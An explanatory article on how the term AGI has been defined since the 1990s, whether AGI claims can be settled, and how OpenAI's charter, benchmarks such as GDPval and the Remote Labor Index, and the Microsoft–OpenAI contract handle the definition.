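# How institutions define AGI, how the definitions have changed, and whether AGI claims can be settled

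## What AGI means and what makes a claim about it resolvable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a label for artificial intelligence of broad, roughly human-level ability. It is usually contrasted with "narrow" AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the common meaning as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but notes that definitions vary. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or come close, with its new model. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years before, while by others machines still lacked essential faculties. More testing would not settle that dispute, because the parties disagree about what to test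 for.

### Where the term came from

In the 1950s, before the term AGI existed, the founders of AI wanted to build "thinking machines" with the capacity of a human mind. Their early attempts fell short, and most researchers turned to specific problems where they could show results, as Wang and Goertzel recount in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI.

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that histories of the term cite is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud examined how self-replicating factories and advanced AI would affect the balance of power between states. He used the term for AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations"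 that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. What mattered to him was whether a machine could take a person's place in running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. He worried about a war machine free of the limits that people impose when they tire, make mistakes and resist orders. He also doubted that AGI would arrive at a single moment, and thought it more realistic that AI would evolve through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

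The phrase then went largely unnoticed until around 2002, when AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative, since narrow AI is real too, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel admits that he did not love the term and that he learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, he complained that the term lacked the pizazz of "Artificial Life".

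Voss (2002), a contributor to the book, had already equated general intelligence with "the ability to learn anything" in *Essentials of general intelligence*. He wanted an AGI to acquire skills by itself and improve its own thinking as it did so. Gubrud had defined a different property, so the term had two meanings before AGI became a research field. A machine that needed years of expensive training for each new job, but then did every job well, might meet Gubrud's definition but would fall short of Voss's. A machine that learned superbly but still knew nothing would interest Voss but have no military use yet.

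The field formed soon after. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that they were giving it one. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he last updated in February 2026, records a workshop of around 40 researchers in 2006, a conference series from 2008 and a journal from 2009. The participants had no consensus on what AGI was or how to build it, but they shared a complaint. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes computer scientists who felt that projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as a pejorative because it divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful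 work and those making no progress.

Goertzel himself found fault with all three words. He objected to "general" because no real system is good at everything, and to "intelligence" because nobody has a clear idea what it means. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, emphasised judgement or good sense, while Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter thought many of the definitions said the same thing in different words. They combined the recurring features (an agent acts in some environment, succeeds at goals there, and can adapt to other goals and environments) into their own definition: "Intelligence measures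 an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They did not claim that it was the correct one, and conceded that it is difficult to argue that any definition is correct in an objective sense.

Researchers could tolerate that, but the situation changed when companies adopted AGI as a goal. OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter, and METR also lists Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the developers that have said they intend to build it. Musser says the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Governments have begun to mention AGI in their strategies, although Pei Wang told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit all of its definitions. Anyone who invests in AGI or makes laws about it needs some way to tell whether it exists.

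### What a claim needs before anyone can settle it

A claim is resolvable if its wording lets people who disagree now agree afterwards whether it came true. They do not have to share a theory of intelligence. They do have to accept five things in advance:

- a fixed text, which nobody may reword once the results start to come in
- a measurable condition, meaning an observation that will come out one way or the other
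- a date
- a source of evidence that both sides can see and trust
- a resolver: the person, panel or company that reads the evidence and gives the verdict.

Forecasters call the written conditions for judging a claim true or false the resolution criteria. People often don't specify what evidence will be used or who will judge it (the resolver), because these details look like formalities. But even a clear condition does little to settle a claim if only the developer has the data, or if rival judges interpret the same data differently.

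The clairvoyance test, from decision analysis (the study of making choices under uncertainty), is a quick way to find ambiguities in a claim's wording. The test uses an imaginary person who knows every future fact, including every measurement anyone will ever make, but cannot read minds. If she can immediately answer yes or no to the claim, the wording is good. If she has to ask what it means, her question identifies the ambiguity.

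Even knowing every test score, product launch and wage statistic up to the end of 2030, she could not judge the claim "AGI by 2030" as it stands. She would still have to ask whether the machine must match the median adult or the best specialist in each field, whether the tasks include physical ones, and whether a single system must do them all. She would also need to know whether a laboratory demonstration counts or the public must be able to use the system, and whether "by 2030" means by the first day of the year or the last. Foresight can't answer these questions because they are about what the claim means.

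Something close to this experiment has happened with real people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the entire internet and would learn much better from much less. Both sides know how language models work, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judge them by the range of tasks they can do, while Bach looks at how efficiently they learn, so another benchmark result would probably not change either side's mind.

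Under the "coffee test", which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AGI is here when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The clairvoyant would need to know how many homes, how many attempts and how much help the test allows. The following invented question supplies those details. Before 1 January 2031, will the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish a report of a trial in which one robot brewed at least half a litre of hot coffee in 18 or more of 20 homes, within 30 minutes each time and without human help? NIST must draw the homes at random from a list of volunteers, and neither the robot nor its developers may have been inside them before the trial. If no such report appears before that date, the answer is no.

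She can answer that question, but it has drawbacks. If NIST never runs the trial, the question resolves to "no" even if capable robots are common, because the criteria depend directly on a report and only indirectly on the ability. A "yes" would establish that a robot can make coffee, but would leave open whether that robot is generally intelligent. Replacing a general definition with a measurable test, which researchers call operationalization, settles an argument only between people who agreed beforehand that the test would count.

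### Vague, ambiguous and drifting terms

The clairvoyant's questions come from different faults in the wording, and the faults need different repairs.

A vague term has no sharp boundary. Gubrud's "essentially any phase" of operations, for example, presumably covers a machine that could handle 99 phases in every hundred and excludes one that could handle 50, but no fact about machines fixes the line in between. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted this in a 2024 interview, saying that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that two people would probably not agree on the month or even the year. The vagueness is harmless in conversation, but for a bet or a contract somebody has to pick a number, even an arbitrary one.

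Adding a number does not clarify an ambiguous term, because the term has several meanings and each would need its own number. Wang finds this ambiguity in the "G" of AGI. Some critics take "general" to mean that a system can solve all problems, which no AGI researcher has proposed. Many people take it to mean all problems that humans can solve, and on that reading large language models look like the right path. Others mean all computable problems, as with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can run. In Wang's own project, NARS, it means that the system can *try* to solve any problem that one can represent to it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a system is general while both using the word properly, unless they first choose one reading and write it down.

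A term drifts when its meaning changes but the word stays the same. In 1970 Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. METR's working definition belongs to this later stage. It describes AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work, including months-long projects, at an "expert level". Leaving out physical work lowers the bar in one respect, but "expert level" is a higher standard than greasing a car requires. An old forecast and a new verdict may therefore concern different things. The only protection against drift is to date the definition and keep the old text.

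### Good science, poor yardstick

None of this makes the researchers' definitions bad. Wang and Goertzel reasonably treated the precise definition of AGI as part of what the field should study. Scientific definitions should stay open to correction. Chemists, for example, revised their definition of an acid more than once as they learned what acids do. But the wording of a claim must stay fixed until the claim is settled.

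Vagueness is not always the obstacle, either. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their one-sentence definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward is bounded. V(μ, π) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. The formula avoids vague words like "essentially" and "most", and it can compare agents of any kind without using humans as the measure. But it sets no threshold for AGI, so even if the clairvoyant knew a system's exact score, she couldn't say whether the system was AGI. If someone supplied a threshold, she could answer, but nobody else could, because no procedure computes K in general.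 A claim can therefore pass the clairvoyance test and still be impossible to settle, because people can't collect the evidence they would need.

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey of the field, Goertzel concluded that metrics for the achievement of human-level AGI might be relatively straightforward. His examples were the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and a robot that can graduate from a university. He thought partial progress was harder to measure. In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Nobody had committed in advance to accepting that result as settling whether AGI had been achieved, and the argument continued.

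Wang concludes that, without a consensus on the definition, statements that AGI has been achieved, or will be in a certain year, are "only personal opinions". That is fair when a claim uses the term without defining it, but too strong when the claim comes with its own criteria, even crude ones. The psychologist Edwin Boring, quoted in Legg and Hutter's collection, wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This explains almost nothing about the mind, but anyone who added a named test, a passing score, a date and an examiner could use it to settle a bet.

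## OpenAI's charter definition and its restatements

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, while it was still a nonprofit research laboratory. The charter describes how OpenAI means to pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

This definition is based on results and sets no conditions on how a machine learns or whether it resembles a mind. OpenAI is therefore closer to Gubrud, who wanted to know whether a machine could take a person's place, than to Voss, who wanted a machine that could learn anything. The definition is also more concrete than most, because people can observe work and put a price on it. But it has several open parameters, which are unstated details needed to decide whether a system qualifies as AGI.

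### The wording, phrase by phrase

The charter sets no threshold for "highly autonomous". A system that finishes a week-long project from one instruction is more autonomous than one that needs a person to approve every step, and most real uses of AI fall between the two. Autonomy also depends on whether the system or a person works out what needs doing, which is a large part of the effort in many jobs. The plural "systems" leaves unclear whether one system must do all the work or a collection of specialised programs can qualify together. The first reading sets a very high bar, while the second admits the narrow AI that people coined the term AGI to exclude.

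The charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. The average adult knows almost no tax law, so a machine could beat the average adult at it and still give bad advice. Beating the median tax lawyer is much harder, and beating the best one is harder still. Read literally, "outperform" also excludes a machine that only matches professionals at everything. The definition doesn't mention cost either. A system that costs $4,000 to do a $400 job slightly better than a person outperforms humans on quality, though no employer would use it.

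"Economically valuable work" includes physical work on any ordinary reading, since people pay for building, nursing and cleaning. Many later definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, but OpenAI has not added the word "cognitive" to the charter. The phrase also does not specify which year's work counts. If machines take over today's work and people move into new jobs, a system could outperform humans at most of the work of 2018 but fall short on most of the work of 2035.

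Whether a machine outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work depends on how work is measured. Suppose desk work takes up 40% of the hours people work in some economy and earns 60% of the wages, and a machine beats people at all of it but at nothing else. The machine would count as AGI if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. Counting occupations or separate tasks could give other answers.

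A machine that qualifies as AGI when work is valued by wages might not keep qualifying. Suppose desk work earns 60% of all wages, and the machine makes it so cheap that its total pay falls by half while other wages stay the same. Desk work's share would then fall to 30/70, or about 43%, and the machine would stop being AGI because it had lowered the pay for the work it does. To avoid this, the definition would have to fix a date for the wages as well as the tasks.

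These gaps made little difference in 2018, when machines were far from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, however "most" was counted. OpenAI's leaders now talk about AGI as near or partly here, which makes the gaps important.

### What OpenAI has said since

In February 2023, Altman's OpenAI post *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The same phrase was on OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* in April 2024. Unlike the 2018 charter's definition, it leaves out autonomy, work and the qualifier "most". A system that was smarter than nearly everyone but needed a person to start and supervise each task might meet the 2023 definition and fail the 2018 one. A set of capable but unintelligent machines might meet only the 2018 one. OpenAI never announced that one definition replaced the other.

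By then Altman had begun to distance himself from the term. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because different companies and people used it to mean different things. That is a fair complaint, but his company's mission still depended on the word. Late in 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described AGI as a continuum, and in 2026 he put progress at "70 to 80% there". That figure is hard to interpret because a continuum has no endpoint unless somebody defines one. Seventy per cent of human abilities, of paid tasks and of the years of research required would be three different claims. OpenAI had sorted progress into five levels in 2024, but Brockman's percentage doesn't correspond to any of them.

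None of these statements changed the charter. The definition in a copy of the charter from 24 June 2026 matches, word for word, the one in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (10 April 2018). The full text of the 2026 copy also matches AGORA's *OpenAI Charter*, an independent copy in an archive of AI policy documents.

OpenAI supplemented the charter on 26 April 2026 with *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). *Our principles* sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It uses the term AGI twice, once for the mission and once for "other AGI efforts", without defining it. It also uses "truly general AI" and "superintelligence" without explaining how they differ from AGI. It does not mention the charter, so readers cannot tell which document takes priority if the two conflict.

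Other texts that are easily confused with the charter have changed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times over nine filings, and that the 2025 form no longer mentions safety. Willison (2026) documents that the company's agreement with Microsoft had its own definition of AGI. Press reports tied that definition to a profit threshold.

So the change at OpenAI is almost entirely in how its leaders interpret and use the term "AGI". Anyone who bet on the charter's definition in 2018 can still argue from the same wording, but they can't treat an executive's remark that AGI is 80% done as a report of progress toward that definition. Readers can easily make this mistake when news stories print such a remark next to the charter's definition.

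### Two tests built from paid work

In autumn 2025 two research teams published tests that come close to measuring what the charter's phrase describes. Both compared AI with professionals on the kind of work people pay for, though neither team presented its test as a way to decide whether AGI had arrived.

OpenAI built one of them, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment or writing a report on an insurance claim. A typical task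 takes an expert about seven hours.

For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by the AI and a professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, produced work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, the top score had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI.

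A 60% win rate on GDPval does not establish that a system meets the charter's definition, although someone reading the charter literally might count it as outperforming humans at "most" work. GDPval covers only digital tasks in 44 occupations, and each task comes with everything the worker needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helped by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average, so that the model had to work out for itself where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to figure out the context. A good GDPval score is therefore weak evidence that a system is "highly autonomous".

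The paper also shows why cost belongs in the definition. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than the experts. But somebody has to check the result, and redo the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is then

M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's time, R is the expert's time to review the work, w is the share of tasks on which the model wins, and H is the expert's time to do the task from scratch. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 39% and H was 404 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, so the expert saves roughly a tenth of the time. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been quicker working alone. Whether GPT-5 outperforms people by a factor of 90 or by hardly anything depends on whether a person must check its work, which is a question about autonomy again.

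For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a team from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI mostly bought completed jobs from freelancers on Upwork instead of asking experts to write tasks. Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a given set of instruments.

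Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the evaluators agreed 94% of the time. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the freelancer.

When the test launched, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables they analysed, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted files in about 18%. The incomplete deliverables included 8-second videos when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value, so the share of the work it could do depends on whether one counts projects or their value.

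Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. (Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, as in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.) Some of the rise comes from better setups. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave newer agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The models also improved. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, although its budget was $150 per project rather than $50, to cover its higher prices.

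### Why the two tests disagree

The same model scores far higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Its successor, GPT-5.2, reached 71% on GDPval, counting ties, and at most 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though at a lower reasoning setting.

The pass mark doesn't explain this. Both tests count a draw with the professional as a success, and GDPval's pass mark is not especially lenient. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 work that had lost, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's. Project length seems a better explanation, but probably not the main one. Models do worse on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. There, models failed at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing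 music, but completed in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

The kind of work seems to matter most. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, usually delivered as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of design, video, audio and 3D modelling, where current models are much weaker. Both selections are somewhat accidental. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end software development because evaluators had to be able to inspect everything in a web browser, although AI does relatively well at software. GDPval omits tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, on proprietary software or on unwritten knowledge that people pick up on the job, and including them would probably lower the scores. The Remote Labor Index may therefore make AI look weaker than it is across paid digital work, and GDPval may make it look stronger,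 but nobody has measured by how much.

Neither test covers physical work, and neither is a representative sample of the economy. Brand and Burnham remark that the tests' names suggest broader coverage than they have, since there is far more remote labour, and far more GDP, than either one includes. They expect that even if AI achieved near-perfect scores, people would delegate more tasks to it and spend more time checking the results, but it would not have replaced whole professions. Mazeika and colleagues go a little further, arguing that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without having trained narrowly for the test, would probably have many of the general abilities that let people move into new jobs. That would bring it closer to AGI in most senses. But they concede that a perfect score on their own test would not show this, because a system could reach 100% and still be worse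 than people at the types of work they left out.

Settling an AGI claim with tests like these would also require paying human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models until it matched the human verdicts. When tried on newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the actual 3D model was crude and malformed. To catch that, a judge has to inspect the 3D file in the relevant software, which AI systems are still poor at operating. The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but applying a definition such as "outperform humans" requires an accurate pass rate.

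The same limit applies to the GDPval figures that outside firms publish. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September 2026. It needed 24 turns per task, against 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. These counts help compare the models' efficiency, but as Brand and Burnham explain, the firm's version of GDPval has an AI compare models with each other and includes no human work, so it can't show whether a model outperforms people.

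### The promise to stop competing

The definition matters most for a commitment elsewhere in the charter. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

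This promise is unusual for a company, and it depends on a forecast. Nobody can estimate the odds of success without knowing what counts as success. In the economy described earlier, desk work is 40% of hours and 60% of wages. Suppose everyone agrees that a rival laboratory has an 80% chance of building AI that beats people at all desk work within two years, and a 5% chance of building AI that beats them at any physical work. If "most" work means most wages, the chance of AGI is about 80% and OpenAI has to stop competing. If it means most hours, the chance is at most 5% and OpenAI can carry on.

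The later restatements make the trigger harder to use. If AGI is a continuum, there is no single event whose probability anyone could estimate. A claim that AGI has already arrived causes a different problem, because the promise applies when another project comes close to AGI "before we do". In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that its own model, GPT-6 Astra, already counts as AGI. If it does, then on a literal reading no rival can ever trigger the promise, even though the danger of a race would be as great as before.

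The charter also doesn't say who decides whether its conditions have been met. In practice OpenAI would estimate the odds, decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and interpret the definition, even though it is the party that would have to stop competing. This conflict of interest has grown since 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders. According to Fortune, the nonprofit foundation now holds 26% of the restructured company, Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. Those shareholders would lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped competing.

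Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) correctly noted that Altman's new principles, unlike the charter, do not mention stepping aside for another project. But the original promise was still in the charter two months later. Altman's closest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He sets no condition that would trigger this collaboration and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI could meet this expectation without deciding what AGI is, but outsiders would find it very hard to show that the company had failed to.

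## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

OpenAI wrote its charter for the public, but it also made a deal with Microsoft that involved AGI. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI existed. Both companies had lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, so they had good reason to define the term precisely.

### A licence for everything short of AGI

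In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. Brockman explained in OpenAI's announcement (2019) that it planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

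The announcement describes an AGI as a system that can reach world-expert level in a field, and do so in more fields than any one person could. It compares this to combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. This definition is much more demanding than the one in the charter, which OpenAI had published 15 months earlier. A system that did most paid jobs slightly better than the people who do them now would meet the charter's definition but fall well short of the announcement's.

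The contract defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter, but this became public only in May 2026, when the contract became a trial exhibit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the definition is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter has the plural "systems", so the contract's singular "system" seems to rule out a collection of specialised programs. Like the charter, the contract doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform or how to measure "most".

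A vague criterion can still work in a contract if the parties agree on who will apply it. By November 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that the system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The board then had six members, three of whom (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) also worked for the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, though he saw no legal obstacle. But he thought a "big dispute" was possible, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

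Under these terms, a declaration would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's systems just as they became most valuable. OpenAI would have been free to keep AGI to itself or share it with whomever it chose, although it might also have lost the goodwill of its main investor. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* reports that Microsoft projected a return of $92 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that his company was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by outsourcing so much of its core development, according to GeekWire.

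### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had added a financial condition in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Outsiders know about this condition only from that report, which drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report's central passage, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in all.

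The figure came from OpenAI's corporate structure. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* explains that OpenAI had capped what early investors could earn, so that profits above the cap would go to its mission. Under the reported condition, Microsoft would keep its rights at least until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay those investors in full. That is a sensible term for an investor to ask for, much as a lender might hold collateral until the borrower can repay.

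The reported wording, "only when", makes the ability to earn $100 billion in profit necessary for AGI but leaves open whether it is sufficient. Many readers took the report to mean that the companies had defined AGI as that amount of profit. Thurrott's headline, *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, is typical. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the agreement as a definition close to the charter's with the returns added. If that is right, the new condition could delay a declaration of AGI but never bring one forward. OpenAI still made the decision, and Microsoft had some protection against a declaration about an impressive but unprofitable system.

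Profit is much easier to check than whether a system meets the charter's definition. Accountants calculate profit by set rules and auditors check their work, so people who disagree about machine intelligence can still agree on the figure. Nobody has comparable figures for the share of paid work at which a machine beats people.

But profit also depends on prices, costs and competitors. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does every job better than any person, and a month later three rivals release equally good systems. Competition then drives the price down to roughly the cost of running the machines, and nobody makes much profit. OpenAI's system would fail the profit condition even though it would be AGI by almost any other definition. A narrow AI that only designed drugs, however, might earn $100 billion over its lifetime and pass.

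Deciding whether OpenAI has the "ability to generate" $100 billion also requires much of the judgement that a number was supposed to remove. If the condition were that OpenAI had *earned* that much, an auditor could settle it, but the companies might wait a long time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If it made $20 billion a year from then on, the total would reach $100 billion at the end of 2033. OpenAI could have the *ability* to earn the money years before that, as soon as it had a good enough system and could persuade Microsoft of its prospects.

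To apply this wording, even the clairvoyant from the clairvoyance test, who knows every dollar OpenAI will ever earn, would have to ask how many years of earnings count, at what prices, and whether to subtract the cost of building the system. A system that could make $8 billion a year would pass over 15 years ($120 billion) but fail over five ($40 billion), and the reported passage doesn't give a period. Somebody would have to make a forecast and defend it, and the two companies would want different answers.

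It is also unclear how much Microsoft still stood to lose. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed up to 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement on its website in November 2023 that Microsoft's licences excluded AGI. The source may have been describing a term that the website left out, or a different agreement. Outsiders could not check because they did not have the text of the contract.

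### The expert panel

By 2025 the leaders of both companies were dismissing the idea that AGI would arrive at a single moment. In February, Nadella said it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for Microsoft to award itself an AGI milestone. In March, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected a "discontinuous moment" but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that their contract still depended on a single event. Only OpenAI could declare that this event had happened, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

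The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025, when Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify it. The joint announcement by OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft sets out what depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer OpenAI's models to developers, would last "until AGI".
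- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period than before.
- Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 in any case, and would now cover models built after AGI.

The last of these terms greatly reduced what Microsoft could lose. Under the terms on OpenAI's website in 2023, a declaration would have shut Microsoft out of AGI. After the change, it would keep access to the models but lose its exclusivity, its access to the research methods and its share of the revenue. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI could no longer end the revenue payments just by announcing AGI, but they would end if the panel agreed that it had been reached.

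The announcement is inconsistent about which event ends the terms. Some terms, including the revenue share, depend on the panel verifying AGI, while exclusivity lasts "until AGI". A limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology applied only "prior to AGI being declared". If OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had verified it in December, the limit would have ended in January and the revenue share in December. Exclusivity could have ended on either date. The contract is presumably more precise, but only the announcement was public.

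The companies didn't name the panel's members or publish its criteria. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that a joint podcast showed Altman and Nadella had no shared definition or timeline, and concluded that AGI had become a "bargaining chip". That description is fair, but a private panel is still a reasonable way to settle a private dispute. Companies often send disagreements to arbitrators whose reasoning stays private. If OpenAI and Microsoft had both agreed to accept the panel's answer, it could have settled whether the revenue share was over, regardless of how the panel reached it. The panel would also have prevented OpenAI from ending the payments just by declaring that it had built AGI.

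For anyone other than Microsoft and OpenAI, the panel's verdict would have been nearly useless as evidence about AGI. A panel applying the charter's wording could verify a machine as AGI if it measured work by wages, but reject the same machine if it measured work by hours. A reader who saw only the word "verified" couldn't tell which method the panel had used, or whether it had also considered profits. A refusal would be even harder to interpret, because it might mean that the machine was too weak, that OpenAI's evidence was incomplete, or that the machine met every condition except a financial one.

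Under the published terms, the panel also could not start an inquiry. Silence from OpenAI could have meant that there was no AGI, or that there was one and OpenAI preferred not to say so. The panel supplied only one of the five things that make a claim resolvable, a resolver, whose identity outsiders did not know.

### How the clause ended

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement the same day to reassure people that their existing deal still stood. They said the contract kept the same definition of AGI and the same procedure for deciding whether it had been achieved (OpenAI, 2026).

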